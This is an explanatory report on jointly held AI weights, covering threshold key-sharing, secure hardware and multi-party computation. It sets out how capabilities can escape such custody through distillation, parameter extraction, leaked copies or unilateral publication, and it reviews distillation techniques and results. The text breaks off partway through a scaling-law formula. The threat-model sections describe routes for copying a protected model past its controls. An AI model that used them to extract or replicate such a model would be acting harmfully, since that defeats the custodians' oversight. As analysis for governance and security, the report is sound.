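# Distillation, model extraction and unilateral release as escapes from jointly held AI weights

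## What joint custody of AI weights protects and what it leaves open

Under joint custody of AI weights, several parties hold an AI model together, so that none of them can use, copy or change it without the consent of others. The parties might be governments, companies, or a company and its regulator. Proposals usually use a threshold scheme from cryptography, which splits a key into shares and restores it only when enough shares are combined. Even if the scheme works perfectly, the model's abilities can still end up outside the arrangement. Somebody may train a second model on the first one's answers, work out some of its weights from those answers, keep a copy that the parties once approved, or publish the weights.

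### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program for combining them. Training sets the weights. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program uses the tokens so far to compute a score (a logit) for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it and starts again. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

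It matters for custody that the weights are a file, because whoever has the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. One version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, has 397 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most users never handle the weights themselves. The provider keeps the model on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), through which users send text and receive tokens. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *From Models to Services*, a survey of the security of such services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that everything an outside caller learns passes through the API, so its design determines how much of the model the caller can observe.

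### Why parties would hold a model together

Cost is one reason to hold weights jointly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion. It argues that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier only by pooling chips, researchers and data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs. Partners who share the cost tend to want some of the control. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes a case without pooling, in which a company might share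 control with an outside body to prove that it complies with a law.

Mutual fear is another reason to share control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a hypothetical Alpha Institute and Beta Institute, each worried about what the other will do with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and Beta gives Alpha the same control over its own use.

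Another reason for joint custody is that a sufficiently capable model could help its holder settle questions on which people deeply disagree, such as which moral views a society's institutions should embody, before anyone else has had a say. Parties who have agreed to deliberate first may want to keep any one of them from controlling the model alone until they finish. Custody then has to hold for the entire deliberation, because a single escape can decide the matter early.

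*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the proposal closest to a threshold scheme for joint custody of weights. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The proposal builds on Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which is based on the international body that set up the first global satellite network. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would need two-thirds of the founders, "if technically feasible". Choosing the values the model is to follow and releasing the weights both count as major decisions, and each would need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders. Forethought also says the project should avoid locking in major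 decisions where it can. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

### How a threshold scheme works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard secret-sharing scheme in 1979. It is based on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Take three keyholders, any two of whom should be able to act, and let the secret key be 5. All arithmetic runs modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. A dealer draws a random slope, here 3, which gives the line

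f(x) = 5 + 3x.

The secret is the value at x = 0. The keyholders receive the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14).

Suppose the holders of (1, 8) and (3, 14) combine their points. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3, and its value one step back from (1, 8) is 8 − 3 = 5. Any other pair of points on the line gives the same answer.

Suppose the holder of (1, 8) tries to find the secret alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 1, the slope would be 7. If it were 12, the slope would be −4, which is 13 modulo 17, and 12 + 13 = 25 leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random, so the share makes no secret more likely than any other. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the key. Real schemes use a prime with dozens of digits instead of 17.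 For a threshold of t shares, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, as *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025) illustrates.

With n shares and a threshold of t, any n − t + 1 holders can block an authorization by refusing. In the example that takes two, so the others can still authorize if one share is lost. Forethought's proposal names nine founding members, which makes a 6-of-9 scheme. Any four members could block decryption, and any six of the others could decrypt without the United States, although it would hold 52% of the votes on ordinary matters. A high threshold makes collusion harder but deadlock more likely, and *ARCHES* warns that if stakeholders shut their parts down too often, the system would not be worth sharing.

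Even in the toy version, once two keyholders have pooled their points on a machine, that machine has the key and can use it again without anyone's approval. The arithmetic protects the key only until its first use. After that, the key's security depends on where the decryption takes place.

### Three custody designs

**A split key with one operator.** The parties encrypt the weight file, split the key and choose an operator to run the model. When enough of them agree, they send their shares to the operator's machines, which rebuild the key, decrypt the file and load plaintext weights into memory. The design uses only ordinary technology and barely slows the model, since decryption happens once, at loading. Its weakness is that it doesn't protect the weights while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*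 that on unprotected machines, anyone with enough privilege can read the weights during inference, including the host's own system software and a person with physical access. Forethought wants encrypted weights as a guard against the United States seizing the data centres. A split key alone would protect the stored file in a seizure but not a model that was already running, which may be why the proposal also gives the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches.

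Under **protected computation**, nobody sees the complete plaintext weights, even while the model runs. Two families of techniques aim at this, with very different overheads.

Secure hardware is the cheap option for joint custody. A trusted execution environment is a region of a chip that encrypts its memory with keys the machine's owner never has. It also produces a signed report of the software loaded into it, so a remote party can check that software before trusting it. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, part of the chip maker's guidance for running private models on other people's machines, describes how the model key is released. The workload starts inside a protected virtual machine, the processor and GPUs send fresh evidence of their state, and a key service hands over the key only if that evidence matches its policy. Joint custody would also require approval from enough keyholders.

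The slowdown from confidential computing has fallen to a level that few operators would notice. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer Blackwell generation, Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 1–3% for inference and 10–13% for training, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. Standard software without the right settings lost 30–40%. They used a single machine with eight GPUs, so their results don't show how large the slowdown is when a model is spread over many machines.

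Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured the overhead of the protection but assumed that it works, which is the weaker part of the case. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have long known of attacks that read secrets from such environments through timing and other side effects. The parties must also trust the manufacturer, whose signature backs every report. Intel and NVIDIA were the manufacturers for the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, so a coalition that wanted to restrain the United States would be relying on two American companies.

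Most existing work on secure hardware for AI weights serves a single owner. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration, described in the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). In it, a custodian lends a model to a borrower who cannot read its weights, and the custodian can switch the model off. It ran on ordinary processors and was not ready for use. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed going further, with chips that could require encryption for any weights leaving them and a valid licence for large computations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described the use of secure hardware to share control among several parties as hypothetical. The chips have improved a great deal since then, but shared control still lacks a public demonstration at scale.

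The other family, secure multi-party computation, replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which each value splits into two random parts that add up to it. Modulo 17, a weight of 5 might become 9 for one party and 13 for the other. To add two hidden values, each party adds its own parts. Multiplication is harder. To multiply x by y, the parties use random numbers a and b and their product c, all three prepared in advance and likewise split. They reveal x − a and y − b, which tell nobody anything because a and b are random, and then compute their parts of

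xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each prepared triple works only once, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token. Zhou and colleagues find that the first test on a model of 7 billion parameters took about five minutes per token, and that most tests use far smaller models. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a much faster run, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model processed 64 tokens of input in 10.6 seconds, excluding network time. That run used up 160 gigabytes of key material prepared for it alone. For a much smaller model, the paper projects that a long-distance link would increase the running time from 1.15 seconds to almost 10, and keyholders in different countries would need such links. The guarantee also assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

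A middle way is to give each party a slice of the model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, found that the training a party would need to rebuild the missing slices depended more on which parts were missing than on how many parameters those parts held. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against a participant who collects slices one after another. At short intervals, neighbouring parties multiply the weights on their shared boundary by a random matrix and its inverse. The two cancel, so the whole model behaves as before, but slices taken at different times no longer fit together. Doing this every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, and repairing a model assembled from mismatched slices took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. These tests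 used models of about a billion parameters and simulated all the parties on one machine. Parties who together hold every slice at the same moment can still assemble the model, and Long and colleagues concede that the method also makes it harder to inspect the weights for safety.

**Full copies under an agreement.** Every party gets a full copy of the weights and promises to use it only as the others allow. This adds no technical overhead, but it also provides no technical protection against a party that breaks its promise. Long and colleagues note that the usual methods of joint training store a complete copy on each participant's machines, so a multinational project could end up with this arrangement without choosing it. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. A licence that delivers the weights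 to each member would be the same arrangement.

There is no published record of several parties holding a frontier model under a threshold scheme. The published work consists of proposals, and of prototypes for single owners or small models. Abecassis and colleagues found no direct precedent even for developing a frontier model multinationally. A company may well split a key among its own staff without announcing it, but that would restrain individual employees and leave the company in full control.

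### A locked file and a capability that can travel

All three designs control a file of weights and the operations on it. The parties care about a capability, such as designing a pathogen or persuading an electorate, and another set of weights may have it too. A capability has escaped when it becomes usable outside joint custody without anyone breaking the threshold scheme. A thief who steals enough key shares does break the scheme, which is a different problem with different remedies.

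Joint custody of the weights leaves open the possibility of copying a model through its answers. Parties who want any benefit from the model must let it answer questions, and since they cannot vote on each one, they jointly authorize a service that answers them all. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) describes a scheme for models that anyone may download but only run with the owner's permission. It argues that if an adversary holds the protected model and can put unlimited authorized queries to it, the answers contain enough information to reconstruct what the model does, and "perfect protection is therefore unattainable". This result does not establish how many answers are needed. The number may be enormous, which is why Cheng concludes that owners have to ration queries. Cheng has a single owner in mind, but the result also applies to joint custody, because adding keyholders does not change what an answer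 reveals.

More keyholders do make a difference where people handle the file itself. Forethought lists the larger number of actors among the drawbacks of an international project, because it could make security harder. The four routes out differ in just this respect:

| Route | What leaves | Who must act | Which designs are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Skills, which a new model learns from the old one's answers | Anyone who can collect enough answers | All three, once the model is in use |
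| Parameter extraction | Some or all of the actual weights | Anyone whose queries return enough numerical detail | All three, if the interface gives that detail |
| Keeping or leaking an authorized copy | The complete weights, to one holder or a few | One recipient of a copy, such as a testing laboratory | Split key and full copies; protected computation once the parties approve an export |
| Publication by one party | The complete weights, to everyone | One party with plaintext weights | Full copies; split key, through the operator; protected computation only after an export |

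Protected computation therefore does a lot to block the two routes that involve taking the weights file, but by itself it does nothing to stop the two that use the model's answers. Full copies of the weights are vulnerable to all four routes.

The names of the first two routes cause confusion. Policy papers in the United States often call distillation "model extraction". Long and colleagues use that phrase both for imitating a model and for recovering one of its layers. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, applies "extraction" to any model information with a stricter release policy than ordinary answers. The difference matters for custody because distillation yields a new model with its own weights, which may be better or worse than the original and need not share its architecture. Parameter extraction recovers the original model's weights, which a party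 could check against the file in the vault.

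## How a model is distilled from its outputs

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of another model, called the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to get versions that cost less to run.

### From prompts to a trained student

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) document most of the procedure in *Compress-Distill*. One of their two teacher models was the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They first chose about 311,000 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, all with known answers, as prompts. The teacher wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each. A program checked each answer against the known one, had the teacher retry wrong answers up to a fixed number of times, and discarded any that were still wrong. This left 283,335 worked solutions.

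The student is then trained to predict each token of the teacher's solutions from the question and the tokens before it. For each prediction, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more probable. This process, called supervised fine-tuning, needs no further contact with the teacher, so cutting off access after the answers have been collected does not prevent it.

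Griot and colleagues stopped there, but a developer who wants a strong model usually goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems, a checker marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This only works if the student sometimes succeeds. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, therefore describes distilled data mostly as a cold start, which trains the student until some of its attempts succeed and it can learn from those.

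### What the teacher's probabilities add

A distiller who can see the teacher's logits has more to work with than the answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the method that most later work builds on. It turns a logit z into a probability with an adjustable temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary conversion. A higher temperature softens the distribution, which means that it moves probability from the favourite to the other options. Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph of a car and gives these logits:

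| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The student's training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q) + α · T² · KL(p⁽ᵀ⁾ ‖ q⁽ᵀ⁾).

CE, the cross-entropy on the true label y, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the right answer at T = 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened distribution q⁽ᵀ⁾ is from the teacher's p⁽ᵀ⁾. It is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all the options, and it is zero when the two agree. α sets the balance between CE and KL, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher. Softening weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.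 The original paper uses cross-entropy for the teacher's part as well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by an amount the student cannot affect, so the training is the same.

Suppose a student's logits for the same photograph are (3, 1, 1). It has the right answer but rates truck and carrot as equally likely. Its cross-entropy on the label is 0.24. At T = 2 its probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which gives a divergence of 0.054 from the teacher, or 0.22 after multiplying by 4. The label part of the loss lowers the scores of truck and carrot by equal amounts, since both are wrong, while the teacher part raises truck's score and lowers carrot's. The student therefore learns which mistakes are reasonable, which reflects how the teacher generalises to unseen pictures.

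Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student model. After they corrected a single setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A language model's skills are much more varied than digit recognition, but the experiment suggests that keyholders who refuse questions on a dangerous subject could still give away some skill in that subject through the probabilities attached to permitted answers.

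In a language model, the options are the tokens of its vocabulary, and the loss applies at every position in a text. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, calculate that storing all the teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. Keeping only the 12 most likely tokens at each position made their student worse than one trained without a teacher, because it became overconfident about those 12. Drawing 12 tokens at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, worked as well as using the full set.

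Their results are relevant to APIs that return only the top few probabilities. When the researchers assigned the missing probability to the token that came next in the text, the top 5 tokens gave 44% of the benefit of full distillation, the top 20 gave 73%, and the top 100 gave 97%. These figures come from a small student (300 million parameters) and a teacher that scored ordinary web text. They suggest that a cap on visible probabilities has to be very low to make much difference.

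### When only text is visible

According to *SODA* (2026), customers of proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude generally get only text. Distillers then fall back on sequence-level distillation, which treats the teacher's whole answer as the correct one. Kim and Rush introduced this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They had the teacher translate the source sentences, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them.

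Text gives only a noisy estimate of the same probabilities. In the photograph example, a distiller who sees only the chosen label gets "car" about 87 times in 100 and "carrot" once or twice, and would need hundreds of answers to estimate how unlikely "carrot" is. But distillation can still work when the logits are hidden. Kim and Rush trained students on whole translations from a teacher, although the translation they kept accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in one language pair. These students did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities for English to German, and about as well for Thai to English. Those were small translation models, and a translation leaves less room for variety than an open-ended request, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

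A bare answer also leaves out how the teacher reached it, which matters more for a hard problem than for a translation. A reasoning trace includes the missing steps. With a 9-billion-parameter student and a light form of fine-tuning, Griot and colleagues measured 86.2% accuracy after training on full traces and 78.1% after training on answers alone. When they fine-tuned all of the student's weights on answers alone, accuracy fell to 55.0%, and nearly every output ran on until it hit the length limit. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that carry out tasks on websites. A student completed 41.5% of its tasks when the training data included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when it did not.

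Developers of reasoning models typically hide the full trace, and some show a summary. How well a summary protects against distillation depends on how it is made. Griot and colleagues had another model shorten the traces to about 14% of their length while keeping the essential steps, and the 9-billion-parameter student still reached 83.0%. A provider could omit those steps from its summaries, which would presumably help the student less. In the web-agent experiment, cutting the reasoning off partway hurt the student more than removing it. Success fell to 31.0% with 500 characters per block of reasoning and to 26.8% with 250, probably because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

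### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student trained only on good solutions may drift further off course after a mistake, because the teacher's solutions never covered the situation it is now in. The problem is worst in long tasks. Suppose the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each token and never recovers once it does. A 1,000-token answer will then contain about 50 bad tokens on average, and doubling the length almost quadruples that number. If the student could recover immediately, the average for the 1,000-token answer would be 0.1.

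On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher mark. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from an American AI company, compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach rate each of one's own moves. For every token in the student's attempt, the teacher computes how probable it would have found that token. The penalty is

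log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If both gave it 0.5, there is no penalty. The average penalty over the student's attempts is again a KL divergence, with the roles of teacher and student reversed.

In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from everything before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the student only the signal that the attempt had failed. The marking also takes little compute, since the teacher processes a finished text once and generates no text itself.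 *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training smaller models with the two methods in sequence, first on the teachers' answers and then on the teachers' logits for the smaller models' own attempts.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to combine its own specialist models into one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trained a separate specialist for each field, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work scored only the token that the student wrote. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compared probabilities across the entire vocabulary because scoring single tokens can make training noisy and unstable.

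An outside customer can't directly use standard on-policy methods, which need the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds that the two models must share a vocabulary, so that their tokens line up. Song and Zheng describe substitutes that work with text alone. For instance, the distiller can send the teacher the beginning of a student's attempt and ask it to continue.

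In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a third model, the discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's answers. They then trained the student until the discriminator could not easily distinguish the two. This method beat plain training on the answers for every student they tried, though the largest student was already within two points of its teacher on their main chat test before training. The discriminator worked from stored answers, whereas marking with logits uses the teacher throughout the student's training, which gives the teacher's custodians longer to notice.

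### The teacher as data cleaner and grader

A distiller can also use the teacher to clean training data and to grade the student's work, neither of which requires the student to imitate the teacher's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the teacher can pick out duplicates, errors and weak material in a training set, and judge the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large codebase has been correctly converted to another programming language. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a distiller may ask the teacher to explain its grades, and so learn what it looks for and how it finds mistakes.

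How much the grading matters is disputed. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Chinese laboratories do not use the strongest American models as graders at scale, because it would cost too much and graders give messy signals. In his view, the known cases involved few samples, and distillation helps mainly at an earlier stage, fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* supports him to some extent, since DeepSeek had the model under training grade its own attempts against written criteria and needed only a small set of human annotations. But a coalition's model would presumably be more capable than any other model its members could use, and a good grader is harder to replace on harder tasks. Because a grade can be very short, limiting the length of answers would hardly restrict this use, and keyholders would have to limit the number of requests instead.

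### What each level of access gives

| Access | What the student gets | Main limitation | Who would have it under joint custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as text | Examples to imitate | The steps and the alternatives are missing | Any user |
| Reasoning traces | Worked solutions | Providers usually hide them | The operator, and keyholders who monitor the model's reasoning |
| Logits | A rating of every alternative, including on the student's own attempts | Direct matching needs a shared vocabulary | The operator, keyholders with detailed testing rights, and users in part if the API returns top probabilities |
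| Internal activations | The intermediate results of the teacher's computation | Little gain over logits | The operator, and keyholders who inspect the model's internals |

These outputs are ordered from least to most useful, but the gaps between them vary. Adding traces to answers helps a great deal on problems that need reasoning. Logits also make it possible to grade the student's work token by token, and they are most useful when they cover the full trace as well as the final answer. The ranking combines separate experiments with different models, so the gap between traces and logits in particular is a matter of judgement.

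Activations are only slightly better than logits for distillation. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) gave all students the same computing budget and found that matching the teacher's inner layers did not consistently beat matching its logits on standard tasks. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) found an advantage of 2–3% for activations, but it built the students from layers copied out of the teacher, which requires access to the teacher's weights. If the student has a different architecture, the distiller must also work out which of its layers correspond to the teacher's. The last layer's activations can be converted into logits, and DeepSeek stored these activations and computed the logits from them when needed. Anyone who receives them along with the small final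 part of the model can do the same.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that distillers inside a company may use internal probabilities and activations, while outsiders often see only outputs. A keyholder's access falls between the two. Parties who distrust each other have good reason to demand reasoning traces and activations, to check that nobody has trained the model to favour one side. The observability paper describes a tool for this kind of inspection and shows that the exported activations form a reusable dataset for training students without running the teacher again, so an archive kept for monitoring is also a distillation dataset. With protected computation, the parties could run the monitoring inside the secure hardware and let only its alerts out. If the key is split but one operator runs the model, that operator sees everything the model computes.

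Keyholders may also get access to earlier versions of the model, since they would want to compare versions before approving a change. Song and Zheng describe a method that measures how a teacher's probabilities changed between the versions before and after reinforcement learning, then trains a student to make the same change. A party with detailed access to both versions could therefore target what the joint project's reinforcement learning had added. A party with a full copy of the weights can use the model without distilling it, but might distil it anyway to get a cheaper model or one whose weights do not match the file in the vault.

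### What the distiller must supply

The largest item a distiller needs is a base model, which has already learned language and general knowledge from a huge body of text. DeepSeek trained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens before the later stages of training. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, totaled 6.4 billion tokens, roughly 5,000 times less. Distilled answers in such quantities refine a model that somebody else has paid to train. Open-weight base models can be downloaded, so few distillers need to train one from scratch.

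But the base model has to suit the teacher. Song and Zheng report that, with a fixed student and amount of training, improving the teacher helps up to a point and can then make the student worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the two models have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher can do something the student has not already learned. Lambert observes that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often teaches better. A jointly held model well ahead of all others might therefore be hard to distill into the students available outside, at least at first.

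The choice of prompts affects which of the teacher's skills the student learns. Lambert says that fine-tuning usually takes around a million prompts and that getting them is often the hardest part. For reinforcement learning, the distiller also needs training environments, such as a code repository with tests or a simulated website, and checkers that the student cannot fool. Beren thinks the variety and robustness of these environments and the errors of the checkers are more of a bottleneck than the cold start. The teacher's answers don't supply the environments or checkers, though a capable teacher could help write them. The student's training and its many practice attempts also take computing power.

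These accounts disagree mainly about how much a distiller depends on the teacher. CNAS argues that at every stage of training, a stronger model's answers allow faster and larger gains than a developer could make alone. Beren replies that DeepSeek successfully trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning without any cold start, though less efficiently, and Lambert thinks that distillation has mattered less since developers scaled up reinforcement learning. If Beren and Lambert are right, distillation mostly saves time for developers who could reach the same results without it, and does little for those who lack environments and computing power. The parties to a joint project would then be unusually well placed to benefit from it, because many would have data centres and experienced staff, and they would know from the project which prompts and environments had worked.

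## How much capability distillation carries over

How closely a student model matches its teacher depends on the skill, the student's base model and whether the training data includes the teacher's reasoning. Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but gained no knowledge. Two years later, students trained on a reasoning model's outputs acquired most of its skill at mathematics.

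### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Their largest training set had 150 million tokens. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

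Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on general knowledge and programming didn't improve either, and adding more conversations didn't help. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student with the most training did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for its base model. That student's answers could be confident, well organised and completely wrong, and raters without expertise often missed the errors.

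Copying a single skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same base model on those alone. Its score rose 7 points to 27%, closing most of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the data behind a base model, and switching to a larger base model helped far more than collecting more answers. They noted that they had tried only plain training on answers, and that using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning might do better. The failure of broad imitation could somewhat reassure the parties to a joint project, but imitating a single skill did work, and a distiller may want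 only one dangerous skill.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on samples they had prepared for their own reasoning model, R1. About three quarters of the samples covered reasoning problems. For each of these problems, they generated several solutions and kept only the correct ones, with the full reasoning trace. They did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models, although they expected that it would have improved them substantially.

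Published figures for the size of this dataset differ. The 6.4 billion tokens mentioned in the previous section is a January 2025 estimate from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which CNAS cites. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total at around 4 billion. The lower figure is right, because the developer's own table lists 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total. Mathematics and code account for 92% of the tokens.

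The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, and MATH is a set of easier contest problems. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
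| Finished R1 | 671 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Earlier version of R1 that wrote the reasoning samples | 671 | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek's own base model, trained on the samples | 671 | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
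| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

An earlier version of R1 wrote the reasoning samples used to train the students, although people usually compare the students with the finished R1. The 32-billion-parameter student scored only 1.4 points below that earlier version on AIME and 8.6 below it on GPQA. DeepSeek's full-sized base model, trained on the same samples, did slightly better than the earlier version. Its 4-point lead on AIME amounts to about one problem, since the test has only 30, but a student could plausibly overtake its teacher when the developers have removed the teacher's mistakes from the samples.

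Losses grow quickly as students get smaller, and they vary by test. The smallest student kept 86% of the finished R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. Its raw score on GPQA was 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two smallest Qwen students also began from base models specialised in mathematics, which raises their mathematics scores. The choice of base model matters as well as size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on AIME than a Qwen student less than half as large.

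Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student, and also scored lower on the other three tests.

Reasoning traces do not explain all of the difference from the 2023 results. DeepSeek's dataset was almost 30 times larger than the one Gudibande and colleagues used, the base models were much better, and the reasoning samples had been checked for correctness. The tests also measured problem solving instead of factual recall. The comparison by Griot and colleagues in the previous section better isolates the effect of the traces, which added about 8 points on their own. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning brings out what a base model already has. A student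 model can learn from traces how to use its knowledge on hard problems, and this seems to take far less data than acquiring the knowledge.

### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined more systematically what determines a student's quality. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. For each model they measured the loss, here the cross-entropy on English text from the web that it had not seen in training. A lower loss means better predictions. The following formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%:

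L_S = L_T + (1 / L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ.

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments.

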